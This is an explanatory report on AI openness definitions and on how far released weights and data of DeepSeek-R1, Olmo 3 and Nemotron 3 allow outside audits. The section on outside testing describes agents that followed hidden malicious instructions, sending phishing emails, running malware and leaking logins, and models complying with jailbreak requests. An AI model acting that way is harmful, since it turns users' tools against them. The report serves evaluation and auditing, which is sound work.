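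The Initiative planned to consider changes to the definition every quarter. In October 2025, a conference session covered recommendations to its board for an updated version, according to All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025). The new version hasn't appeared, and the Initiative's site still listed version 1.0 on 1 December 2026, when it posted *ATO 2026* (2026). Its AI work now falls mainly to a new fellowship, which the Open Source Initiative's *UN Open Source Week, AI Fellowship, and 2025 Annual Report* (2026) announced in July.

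The Open Source Initiative has changed how it explains the rule, though. In the 2025 conference report, it said the rule requires the complete training data, or detailed information when distribution "isn't possible". In September 2026 it said the rule requires either the data or a detailed account of how the developer built it, without any condition. A company that withholds data it could distribute would fail the 2025 version but could pass the 2026 one.

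On 29 May 2026 the G7's digital and technology ministers approved a non-binding document, which the Initiative helped to draft, with a stricter rule on training data. It defines four labels for models. A model is "weights available" if its licence restricts use and "open weights" if it doesn't. "Open source AI" also requires the training code and data, with exceptions only where sharing the data is "legally or technically impossible". "Open source AI with open data" allows no exceptions. The Open Source Initiative (2026) acknowledges that the document restricts the reasons for withholding data. It also notes that the document is more lenient in one way, since a developer who publishes the data doesn't also have to describe it.

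OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) concludes that the Definition "did not gain support". OpenUK isn't neutral, since its chief executive, Amanda Brock, was one of the Definition's first critics (FOSS Force, 2025). The Definition also has endorsers, including Mozilla, EleutherAI and Bloomberg. Among companies that release prominent models, though, the evidence supports OpenUK's conclusion, since Mozilla's September count found no data recipe for any of the sixteen releases it covered.

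### Grading releases: the Model Openness Framework

OpenUK prefers to measure each component separately. Maffulli defended a pass-or-fail rule at the 2025 conference. He compared it to a gate and said that Linux and BSD are both open source despite their different licences. A threshold is useful to lawmakers who want to exempt open source models from some duties, but less useful to an auditor who needs to know which of the hospital's two passing releases is on offer.

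*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) instead sorts releases into three classes. The Initiative's volunteers had voted on an early version of the framework's list of components.

| Class | What the developer must publish | What an auditor gains |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Model architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, and short documents (a model card and a data card) describing the model and its data | Direct testing, and the developer's own account of the data |
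| II, Open Tooling | All of Class III, plus the code for training, running and evaluating the model, the evaluation data, and supporting software | A way to repeat the developer's tests and see how training worked |
| I, Open Science | All of Class II, plus a research paper, the training datasets, the data-processing code, and intermediate checkpoints with logs | A way to search the data and trace when a behaviour appeared |

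The framework is still strict about licences. Weights don't count if their licence restricts how people use them, so a release with such weights gets no class. Training datasets, however, can come under any licence or none. This suits an audit, because an auditor needs to read the data but doesn't need to republish it.

The hospital's release with described records could reach Class II if the group also published its evaluation results and the other documents, which the Definition doesn't require. It couldn't reach Class I without the records. The framework thus gives a medical model a middle grade, without calling it open source or grouping it with releases of weights alone. The framework is weaker than the Definition in one respect, because a developer can reach Class II without publishing the code that filtered the data. An outsider checking a claim about removing dangerous biology may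 therefore learn more from a release that only meets the Definition.

Even in Class I, information about a model's lineage is largely optional, although the file that accompanies each release has a field for the original model. Developers also grade their own releases, and White and colleagues rely on honesty, the risk to a developer's reputation, and disputes filed by other people. Le Hors (2026), in *MOT*, presented the online tool that assigns the classes as a way to fight "open-washing". The tool can expose a developer who calls a restricted release "open", but it can't show that the published data is what the developer trained on.

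### Open parts and the effects people hope for

Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, argue that any check on components alone, whether pass/fail or graded, can overlook the purpose of openness. They draw on system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations in it. For example, an operator who misunderstands a machine can cause an accident even when every part works.

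They distinguish the properties of a release (its licence and available parts) from the actions it allows (such as modifying the model) and the effects people want (such as transparency or autonomy). In their imaginary example, an organisation publishes the weights, code and data of a language model for a minority dialect, hoping that speakers will adapt it to their needs. The speakers may not know what "open source" means, or that they can download and change the model. They may lack money for computing, or face restrictive rules on their digital infrastructure. If the organisation doesn't own the dataset, speakers may be unable to have their own texts removed. Local institutions might adapt the model at first and then find that they can't maintain it without the organisation's help.

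An audit can fail in much the same way. The Definition assumes a skilled person, but not one with a lot of money. If nobody outside can afford to retrain a large model, publishing all the code and data won't settle whether the developer built it as claimed. Paris and Rismani have no measured cases and don't offer a test for when openness has succeeded. Their argument does weaken the assumption that a release stays as open as it was on its first day. The Open Source Initiative admits that public training data can disappear as websites remove it or links break, so a model that passed in 2024 can become harder to audit without any change by its developer. The argument doesn't weaken the case for publishing the data, because even a skilled, well-funded auditor can't search records that the developer has withheld.

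## DeepSeek-R1: weights and a paper, without data or training code

In January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released the weights of its model R1 and a paper on how it had trained the model, but not the training data or code. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks, and its release caused the US stock market to fall sharply. By September people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, more than any other open-weight model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

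### What DeepSeek published, and when

The abstract of the original *DeepSeek-R1* preprint (2025) lists eight models: R1, an experimental forerunner called R1-Zero, and six smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. DeepSeek made the six by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. It also published code for running the models, and had already released R1's base model, V3-Base, in December 2024.

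DeepSeek withheld the pretraining text, nearly all the questions and examples it used in post-training, the reward models, the training code, and three intermediate checkpoints from R1's post-training. The licence was permissive, but a news report quoted in the Open Source Initiative forum thread *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?* pointed out that R1 wasn't open source by the usual definition, because "some of the tools used to build it are shrouded in mystery".

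*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues), the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the referees, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human and added details about the training data and safety. It also disclosed R1's cost for the first time, $294,000 of computing on top of about $6 million for the base model.

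DeepSeek gave the referees more than a cost figure. In January it had listed several methods it had explored for making R1's first fine-tuning examples, such as prompting models for detailed answers and having people refine the results, but had not said which produced the final set. The supplement to the Nature paper describes the procedure and includes some of the prompts. DeepSeek also posted samples of its post-training data, but not the full datasets. These disclosures still fall well short of the Open Source AI Definition, which requires the complete training code.

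### The recipe, and where a rebuilder has to guess

DeepSeek trained V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. Someone reproducing R1 can download V3-Base and skip this stage, but someone auditing the training data can't skip it, and DeepSeek doesn't identify the sites or books or give their proportions.

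DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it any worked answers. The questions covered mathematics, coding, science and logic, and all had answers that a program could mark. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and there was a separate reward for using the required format.

The training method, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the other 15:

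advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward, ignoring the format reward, is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training code then adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method also limits how much a single update can gain from any one answer, and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

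Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to recheck its work.

Anyone trying to reproduce the training has to find new questions, along with reference answers and test programs to grade the responses. The number of questions used is also uncertain. DeepSeek used 32 questions per step and says the whole run made 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions. Its table of reinforcement learning data lists only about 80,000 in the four subjects. There may be a simple explanation, such as a larger question set for R1-Zero, but nobody can check it without the data.

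R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model did poorly on ordinary requests. DeepSeek therefore built R1 from V3-Base in four stages.

1. DeepSeek collected thousands of questions, had R1-Zero answer each one several times, and kept the answers that were both correct and readable. People rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on these examples. A rebuilder has to guess the questions, the exact number of examples and what the annotators thought sounded natural.

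2. DeepSeek repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language. The Nature paper gives most of the settings, but not how many steps this stage took.

3. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were correct answers that the model from the second stage had written. The other 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and "self-cognition", and DeepSeek had reused some of them from its earlier V3 model. A rebuilder can generate new reasoning answers, but has only general descriptions of the rest.

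4. DeepSeek ran 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. In the last 400 it added scores from two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It had trained the first on 66,000 pairs of answers, with V3 as the judge, and the second on 106,000 prompts whose responses carried a "safe" or "unsafe" label. It kept this part short because the model began to earn higher helpfulness scores while getting worse at programming problems. A rebuilder has neither the reward models nor the labelled data.

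R1's AIME scores after its four training stages were 59.0%, 74.0%, 78.1% and 79.8%, and the finished model was only slightly better at these problems than R1-Zero. The later stages mostly made it a better assistant. R1 scored 83.3% on a test of following precise instructions, compared with 46.6% for R1-Zero. DeepSeek published scores on both tests for the three intermediate models, but not their weights. It also described each module of its reinforcement learning software but did not release the software.

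DeepSeek explains in the supplement why R1 thinks aloud in the first person, which users may take as a sign of something human-like inside it. The company says it wrote this style into the early fine-tuning examples, mainly to make the product more pleasant to use, and that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. R1-Zero tended to use "we" or no pronoun. An auditor with only R1's weights would have had trouble finding out why R1 writes this way.

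DeepSeek discloses much less about where its data came from. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores developers on how much they disclose, and its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company 4 out of 15 points on the opening questions, which all concern data. DeepSeek gets credit for explaining its model-generated data and, in general terms, its filtering, but not for identifying its main public, licensed or human-made sources or its web crawler. Someone had asked for the crawler's name on DeepSeek's GitHub page and got no answer. In a critical review of the R1 study, Huimin Peng of Guilin Medical University recommends mandatory structured documentation of data and independent auditing, and also questions how well the peer review worked.

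### Open-R1: filling the gaps from outside

Within days of the release, engineers at Hugging Face began trying to rebuild the missing parts in public. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) sets out three steps: copy the smaller models by training on R1's outputs, repeat the pure reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and train a base model into a finished reasoning model in several stages. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face machine-learning engineer and one of the Nature referees, asked in a May 2025 talk, *DeepSeek-R1 and the Rise of Open Large Reasoning Models*, whether anyone could train fully open reasoning models.

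The team finished the first step that month. Because DeepSeek had not published its 800,000 examples, the engineers had R1 write new ones. They released 220,000 worked mathematics answers in February, 100,000 solutions to 10,000 competitive programming problems in March, and a checked set of 350,000 answers in mathematics, coding and science in May. They then used the last set to train the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model that DeepSeek had used for its own version.

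| Test | Hugging Face's rebuild | DeepSeek's original |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.4 | 37.4 |

The two models are close on three of the tests. The AIME gap means little because the competition has only 30 problems, but the rebuild is clearly behind on MATH-500. In programming, a 32-billion-weight model that Hugging Face trained on its March data beat R1 itself on a set of olympiad problems that the team had assembled.

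Even checking DeepSeek's published scores involved some guesswork. In January DeepSeek wrote that it sampled between 4 and 64 answers per question, but did not give the number for each test. In its *Open-R1* update after the first week, Hugging Face matched DeepSeek's scores on MATH-500 and mostly came within a few points on the other tests. The largest gap was on AIME, where the biggest of the six small models scored 63.0% against DeepSeek's reported 70.0%. Hugging Face attributed the differences to the sampling. DeepSeek later gave the number of answers for each test in the Nature supplement, and Hugging Face had guessed correctly for AIME (64) and wrongly for the other three tests.

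By May 2026 the project's page still marked only the first step as complete. The second step needed large new sets of questions and large models. DeepSeek reports that reinforcement learning brought no meaningful gain on AIME in its early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion weights, but started to work at 32 billion and above.

Training on R1's outputs also works better for a small team than reinforcement learning alone. When DeepSeek put a 32-billion-weight Qwen model through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% on AIME, while a model of the same size trained on R1's answers scored 72.6%. Teams trying to reproduce R1 therefore have a strong reason to train on its outputs, so their models partly derive from R1. Hugging Face's model has public code and data, but R1 generated that data. R1's own training data is not public, and a trait can pass from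 one model to another through its outputs. Open-R1 recovered a working method and produced a useful dataset, but it could not recover the data DeepSeek used to train R1.

### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

In January 2025 the press reported that people at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would have improved it with fewer resources. DeepSeek told the Nature referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models. It acknowledged that its base model was trained on web text, including any AI-generated text already there.

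In the supplement, DeepSeek writes that some of the web pages in V3-Base's training data contained a "significant number" of answers from OpenAI models, so the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. It adds that it did not intentionally include OpenAI's outputs in the last part of pretraining. DeepSeek gives V3-Base's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. If that date is right, any OpenAI text in the training data came from older models that did not reason at length.

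DeepSeek's denial to the referees concerned reasoning examples, and its denial in the supplement concerned pretraining. Neither clearly covers the roughly 200,000 non-reasoning examples from the third stage, including those reused from V3. DeepSeek describes that set in a paragraph and has published only samples of its post-training data.

DeepSeek's best evidence that a model can learn to reason better without copying a reasoning model is an experiment on another company's model. DeepSeek took Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1, and trained it by reinforcement learning alone. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the ordinary chat version and 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. This is good evidence for the claim, but it doesn't show what DeepSeek used to train R1.

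Tunstall similarly told Scientific American that he couldn't be 100% sure R1 wasn't trained on OpenAI examples, but that other labs' replications suggested the recipe was good enough not to need them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

The weights couldn't settle the question because they don't record where R1's training data came from. If R1 uses a phrase typical of ChatGPT, it might have learned the phrase from web pages containing ChatGPT's answers or from examples that DeepSeek deliberately collected from OpenAI, and the effect on the weights could be much the same. The dispute is about intent and quantity, while tests that infer lineage can show only that two models resemble each other, which DeepSeek's admission of the indirect route through web pages already explains. The fine-tuning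 data would help a good deal if it were complete. OpenAI might learn more from its own records of who had used its models than from anything DeepSeek released.

The available evidence makes DeepSeek's denial about reasoning examples plausible and the case for large-scale copying weak. But the denial rests largely on DeepSeek's word, even after peer review by experts who could draw on eight months of public experiments.

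### What outsiders found by testing the models

Testers had much more success finding out what the models do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared R1, its updated version R1-0528, and DeepSeek's V3.1 with four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It published the results in September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

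CAISI tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, by hiding malicious instructions where the agents would come across them. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times as likely to obey as agents running on the leading American models. In the simulation, agents that obeyed sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' login details. CAISI also made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, against 8% for the American models.

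DeepSeek's own safety assessment seems milder. Guo and colleagues rate the model's built-in safety as moderate, comparable with GPT-4o's, and as superior once DeepSeek adds its "risk control system", a separate check on conversations that doesn't come with the weights. Some of the American models in the comparison were available only through their makers' services, which may have had their own filters, and these could account for part of the gap. The comparison is still the right one for anyone who wants to know what R1 does on their own machine.

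According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, CAISI also tested political content with 190 open-ended questions, and DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. In a later evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI used more questions and measured censorship as the share of the party's talking points that each model's answers agreed with. Kimi K2 Thinking and R1-0528 both scored roughly 26% in Chinese, while Kimi scored 7% in English. CAISI warns that these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

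CAISI is not entirely neutral about these results. The US Commerce Secretary used the 2025 announcement to declare that "American AI dominates". But DeepSeek's models are free to download, so anyone who doubts the figures can run similar tests.

Nobody outside DeepSeek can fully explain R1's answers to political questions, but the released models would let an auditor narrow down the cause. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without the V3 examples or the safety reward model, so if R1-Zero answers a political question frankly and R1 doesn't, the later training stages are the likely cause. The auditor couldn't trace it further, because DeepSeek withheld the three checkpoints between V3-Base and R1 and the training examples that might explain the difference.

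### DeepSeek's releases in 2026

In January 2026, DeepSeek expanded the *DeepSeek-R1* preprint to include the training settings, both reward models and the details of each round of reinforcement learning. It has still not released the data or training code.

DeepSeek released its next big model, V4 Pro, in April 2026, again with open weights and a technical report. It's less clear whether DeepSeek has disclosed more about V4's training data than it did about R1's. The official US evaluation, by CAISI (2026), covers ability and cost but not training data.

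That evaluation is an example of what released weights allow. CAISI ran V4 on rented chips and first reproduced DeepSeek's score on one science test to check its setup. V4 was about level with American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but about eight months behind on CAISI's, which CAISI had fixed in advance and which included tests that aren't public. In one private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 solved 44% of the tasks and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 60%.

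CAISI doesn't say why the results differ. DeepSeek may have picked tests that suited its model, or versions of some public questions may have got into the training data. With R1, DeepSeek had tried to keep test questions out by deleting any text that shared a run of ten words or word-pieces with one, about six million texts in mathematics alone, but it conceded that the filter would miss paraphrases. Outsiders could search for those paraphrases if they had the training data, but without it they have to keep writing questions that the developer has never seen.

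## Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3: full and partial release of training data

Two releases since R1 let outsiders search a model's training text. In November 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmo 3 with the training data for every stage. In March 2026 the chip company NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Super with its training recipe and much of its training data.

### What Ai2 published

Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, with 7 and 32 billion weights. Ai2 made three versions from the base models. Think reasons at length, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning straight from the base model, much as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. A few weeks later, according to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement, it added Olmo 3.1, whose reasoning model had another 21 days of reinforcement learning.

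*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the data for each stage. Ai2 published the text it trained on and the larger pool it chose that text from.

| Stage | Text used in training | Larger pool |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on web pages, code, academic PDFs and Wikipedia | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens | 9 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining, a short stage heavy in mathematics, code and question-answering | 100 billion | 2 trillion |
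| Long-context extension, which teaches the model to handle long documents | 50 billion (small model) or 100 billion (large model) | 640 billion |
| Post-training | Worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning questions | |

Ai2 also released the intermediate checkpoints, training logs, and code for processing the data, training the models and testing them.

Ettinger and colleagues report how many academic PDFs remained after each filter. Ai2's crawler collected 238 million. Dropping spam, non-English documents and files whose text was hard to extract left 160 million, and removing near-duplicates left 156 million. A privacy filter, which used another company's language model to look for documents such as bank statements, reduced this to 148 million. Further quality filters, such as one that removed documents that were more than 30% tables, left 108 million.

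Ai2 then sorted web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, trained many tiny models on different blends, and used their test scores to predict the best blend. Science and software make up a much larger share of that blend than of the web, and Ai2 allowed the best pages to be repeated up to seven times. Someone who wonders why Olmo knows more about programming than about other subjects can look up the decision behind it.

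As with Open-R1's data, some of this text came from models whose own training data isn't public. About 58% of the midtraining text is synthetic, based on the sizes Ettinger and colleagues list. Other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, wrote or rewrote most of it. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) uses public documents to trace 409 earlier models and datasets behind Olmo 3 Instruct, up to eight steps back, and 465 behind Nemotron 3 Super. Both are minimum counts because some of those models and datasets have little documentation.

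### Tracing an answer to training text

Ai2's OLMoTrace tool matches a model's answers to its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool running on the previous generation, OLMo 2, whose training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

Scanning that much text for every phrase in an answer would take far too long, so Ai2 builds an index beforehand. The index lists every position in the training text, sorted by the words that follow it. To find a phrase, the system checks the middle of the index, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. With 4.6 trillion positions, this takes about 42 steps.

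The tool finds the longest passages in each answer that appear word for word in the training data and don't run past the end of a sentence. It keeps the rarest, roughly one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how well they fit the whole exchange. On 98 conversations, this took 4.5 seconds on average. GPT-4o rated the top document's relevance at 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3, so even that document is often only partly relevant.

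In one example, OLMo solved a problem from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, and the tool found one line of the model's working in the post-training data. The line calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is a standard exercise, so the match is little evidence that the model had memorised the solution. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as the cause of an answer.

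The tool can also miss real sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code in which variable names and other names had been changed. It worked well on 7-token snippets, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points below another method on a 100-point measure of how high each ranked the true source. Each changed name breaks a long match into short pieces that also appear in many unrelated documents.

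*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Riedl and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Georgia Tech, examined which kinds of text support social reasoning, such as guessing what someone feels or intends. To get closer to causes, the team used influence scores, which estimate from the model's internal calculations how much a training document affected its answers to a set of test questions. Scores for single documents were too noisy, so the team added them up over 576 categories of text.

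According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, the team scored about 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents in Olmo 3's data, from all the categories. Social reasoning relied unusually heavily on literature, writing about social life, customer support and question-and-answer threads. Science questions, and even factual questions about social science, relied more on explanatory writing. When the team made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, its social reasoning score fell further than when it unlearned random ones.

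Riedl and colleagues call this partial validation, which seems right. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen a document, and it may damage the model in other ways. Still, an auditor could use the same steps to investigate, for instance, a model's evasive answers about a government, and produce a short list of suspect categories of training data rather than guessing.

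### Looking for test questions

If a test question was in the training data, a correct answer may show only that the model memorized it. DeepSeek tried to filter such questions out of R1's data, but outsiders could not verify the result. Ai2 published its search tool, decon, with its training data, so anyone can rerun the check or write a stricter one.

The tool takes short runs of words at regular intervals from each training document and compares them with the test questions. When it finds a match, it checks how far the overlap extends into the neighbouring text, and Ai2 deletes the document if the overlap is long enough. Ettinger and colleagues report that the first version failed on two reading tests. It struggled with one of them, DROP, because the questions are short and refer to a separate passage. The tool now compares questions, answers and passages separately.

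Ai2 searched for test questions only in the midtraining and long-context data, citing evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. Test questions may therefore remain in the pretraining text, but outsiders can look for them because that text is public.

Open data also reveals training aimed at particular benchmarks, which a search for copied questions would miss. For each of the 7,500 practice problems that come with MATH, a mathematics benchmark, Ai2 generated 100 similar ones. Adding this material in a short trial run raised the model's MATH score by 13.2 points. NVIDIA did something comparable for Nemotron 3 Super. *Stage 0*, its guide to pretraining the model, lists about 15 million Python exercises built from the programming concepts in HumanEval, a coding test, and 3.5 million multiple-choice questions modelled on the practice set of MMLU, a general-knowledge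 test. It also reports the model's scores on MMLU and an extended HumanEval. This isn't cheating, and the practice may teach real skills, but the scores probably overstate how well the models would do on unfamiliar kinds of question. Someone with only the weights could not know that the models had trained on this material.

Test questions hidden in training data can also distort research on training methods. Ettinger and colleagues point to studies in which models improved as much with meaningless rewards as with correct ones, possibly because their undisclosed training data already contained the test questions. A similar doubt applies to DeepSeek's experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, its best evidence that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without copying. Ai2 removed overlaps between the RL-Zero questions and the earlier training data so that others could run such experiments without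 this problem.

### Following a fact through the checkpoints

If a model gives a false date for an event, an auditor can ask each checkpoint for the date, find the first that gives the false one, and search only the text the model trained on between the previous checkpoint and that one. This requires knowing the order of the training data as well as its contents.

NVIDIA's guide shows how much this could narrow a search. During Nemotron's pretraining, the company worked with checkpoints about 50 billion tokens apart, or 0.2% of the whole run. However, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists no checkpoints from the middle of pretraining among its releases. It lists the base model, the finished model in three number formats, and the reward model, a component that DeepSeek withheld for R1.

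Models also forget, as Olmo did in the experiment that the Open Source Initiative uses as its example. Auditors who test only the final weights can't easily tell whether a model was never trained on a fact or was trained on it and forgot it. This matters when a developer claims to have kept certain material out of training.

A low score at one checkpoint isn't evidence of forgetting, though. NVIDIA found that scores fluctuated between checkpoints and that averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints raised its benchmark average by 2 to 4 points. Ai2 averaged four checkpoints at a time to track its larger model. An auditor should also average checkpoints, or at least check that the model still can't recall a fact at later checkpoints.

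In November 2026 Ai2 released a set of models designed for this kind of work. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five base models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, and 1,707 checkpoints, most saved every 1,000 steps. The smallest model takes about a day to pretrain on one machine with eight chips, so a university group could repeat the whole run several times with different data.

### Changing the data and training again

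Retraining a model without a filter is the most direct way to learn what the filter did, but it is expensive for the full 32-billion-weight Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues put the original run at about 56 days on 1,024 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Ai2 therefore tested its own choices on a smaller scale. To judge its blend of web topics, it trained models with one billion weights on either the natural mixture of the web or the chosen blend, then measured how well they predicted correct answers on 54 tasks. The chosen blend improved the average by 0.056 bits per byte and made 13 tasks worse, none by more than 0.035. To judge a single dataset for midtraining, Ai2 typically continued training on 5 billion tokens from it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared the result with a run on web text alone. At the original pretraining's cost per token, 10 billion tokens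 would cost less than $4,000 even for the larger model.

An outsider could use either method to study safety, for instance by leaving out a topic and measuring what the model no longer knows. However, small models and short runs may not predict the results of a full run. The published pools also limit which filters people can test. They contain low-quality pages that Ai2 chose not to use, so an outsider can reverse that choice. But Ai2 cleaned the pools before publishing them, so anyone testing the privacy filter would have to find the deleted PDFs elsewhere.

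Post-training takes less compute to repeat, and it's where Ai2's data has helped most with a safety question. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, looked at Olmo's preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This training improved Olmo's general abilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as a request for dangerous instructions framed as fiction. Ai2 reports that Goodfire traced part of the change to individual pairs in which the "better" answer helped with the request and the "worse" one discouraged it. Goodfire then altered the training data to see whether it could reduce the harmful compliance while keeping the improved abilities.

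The same method, which predicts the effects of preference data before a full training run, also found unexpected changes. One group of examples made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. This behavior is harmless, but auditors would not have thought to test for it, and they could miss a dangerous one for the same reason.

Ai2 selects success stories for its website, and Olmo doesn't represent every model. Olmo 3.1 Think matches the similar-sized Qwen 3 on AIME 2024 but trails it by about 10 points on graduate-level science, and the strongest open-weight models are much larger than either. Tracing how Olmo acquired a behavior gives researchers ideas about where to look in other models, but it doesn't explain a behavior in Kimi or DeepSeek.

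### What NVIDIA left out of Nemotron 3 Super

NVIDIA (2025) announced the Nemotron 3 family and promised to release the weights, software, recipes and all the data it had the right to redistribute. Nemotron 3 Super has about 120 billion weights and was trained on 25 trillion tokens, four times as much text as Olmo 3. The first 20 trillion tokens gave it broad coverage, and the last 5 trillion came from higher-quality sources.

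NVIDIA publishes more about Nemotron 3 than DeepSeek did about R1. The model card lists the datasets, and NVIDIA describes the released part as "major portions" of the pretraining text. The guide breaks down the data mixture for each phase. NVIDIA has also released fine-tuning data and reinforcement learning environments.

In the pretraining guide, NVIDIA estimates that the released datasets cover 8 to 10 trillion tokens, or "~40–50%" of the mixture. These figures don't agree, because 8 to 10 trillion is only 32% to 40% of the mixture's 25 trillion tokens. NVIDIA lists the missing data as code (about 14% of the mixture), a second code collection (2%), a set of crawled text that includes Reddit (2%), and academic text (2%). These add up to 20%, so even if half the mixture was released, another 30% is neither released nor explained. Training on the same text several times might account for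 some of it, since that requires less distinct text, but NVIDIA doesn't give that explanation.

NVIDIA's public recipes for rebuilding the model use only the data it released. The *Nemotron 3 Super Training Recipe* warns that results will differ from those in the technical report, for which NVIDIA also used proprietary data.

### What a search of half the data can settle

If Nemotron sometimes added a line to programs it wrote that sent data to an unfamiliar web address, an auditor could search the released training data for that address. A match would give the auditor a possible cause to investigate. The auditor would learn almost nothing from finding no match, because such a line would most likely come from the code in the training data, and NVIDIA withheld about 3.5 trillion tokens of that code.

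With Olmo 3, a failed search of the published data is stronger evidence that a text was not used in training. If the model produces a web address that appears nowhere in the data, it probably made the address up or assembled it from pieces, since a web address has to match exactly. A match does not prove that the larger model saw the text, because the pretraining mix holds up to 5.9 trillion tokens and that model trained on only 5.5 trillion.

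A partial release can therefore support claims that something was in the training data, but not claims that something was absent. Most claims that matter for safety are about absence, such as a claim that the developer removed dangerous biology. So are claims that the developer kept out test questions. Nemotron's base model scored 79.4% on the extended HumanEval coding test, but an outsider checking for leaked answers couldn't search the code collections, where those answers would most likely be.

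NVIDIA's list of missing categories helps auditors somewhat. They can expect a fairly thorough search for Wikipedia's influence, and they know that searching for the influence of code isn't worthwhile. But because of the unexplained 30%, nobody can be sure that any released category is complete.

The partial release affects the other audit questions less. Auditors can still test the weights as usual, and if the base model lacks a behavior, they can look for its cause in the released post-training data. Nobody can confirm that NVIDIA built the model as described, because rebuilding it would require the missing text. Ai2 has published the materials needed to repeat Olmo's training, but showing that Olmo's weights came from them would require recomputing the weights exactly, which ordinary training doesn't allow.

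### Reading, searching and sampling

Nobody will read all this text. At about three-quarters of an English word per token, 5.9 trillion tokens are about 4.4 trillion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 150,000 years. At $20 an hour, the reading would cost about $5.9 billion, over 2,000 times as much as training the model. Skipping repeated pages would not reduce the total enough to matter. Reading NVIDIA's 25 trillion tokens at the same rate would take more than 600,000 years.

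The later training stages use less data. One person would need about 2,500 years to read Olmo 3's midtraining data. OLMo 2's post-training data, at 1.6 billion tokens, would take one person 40 years, so a team of 40 could read it in a year. That is one reason to want the post-training data even from a developer that won't publish the rest.

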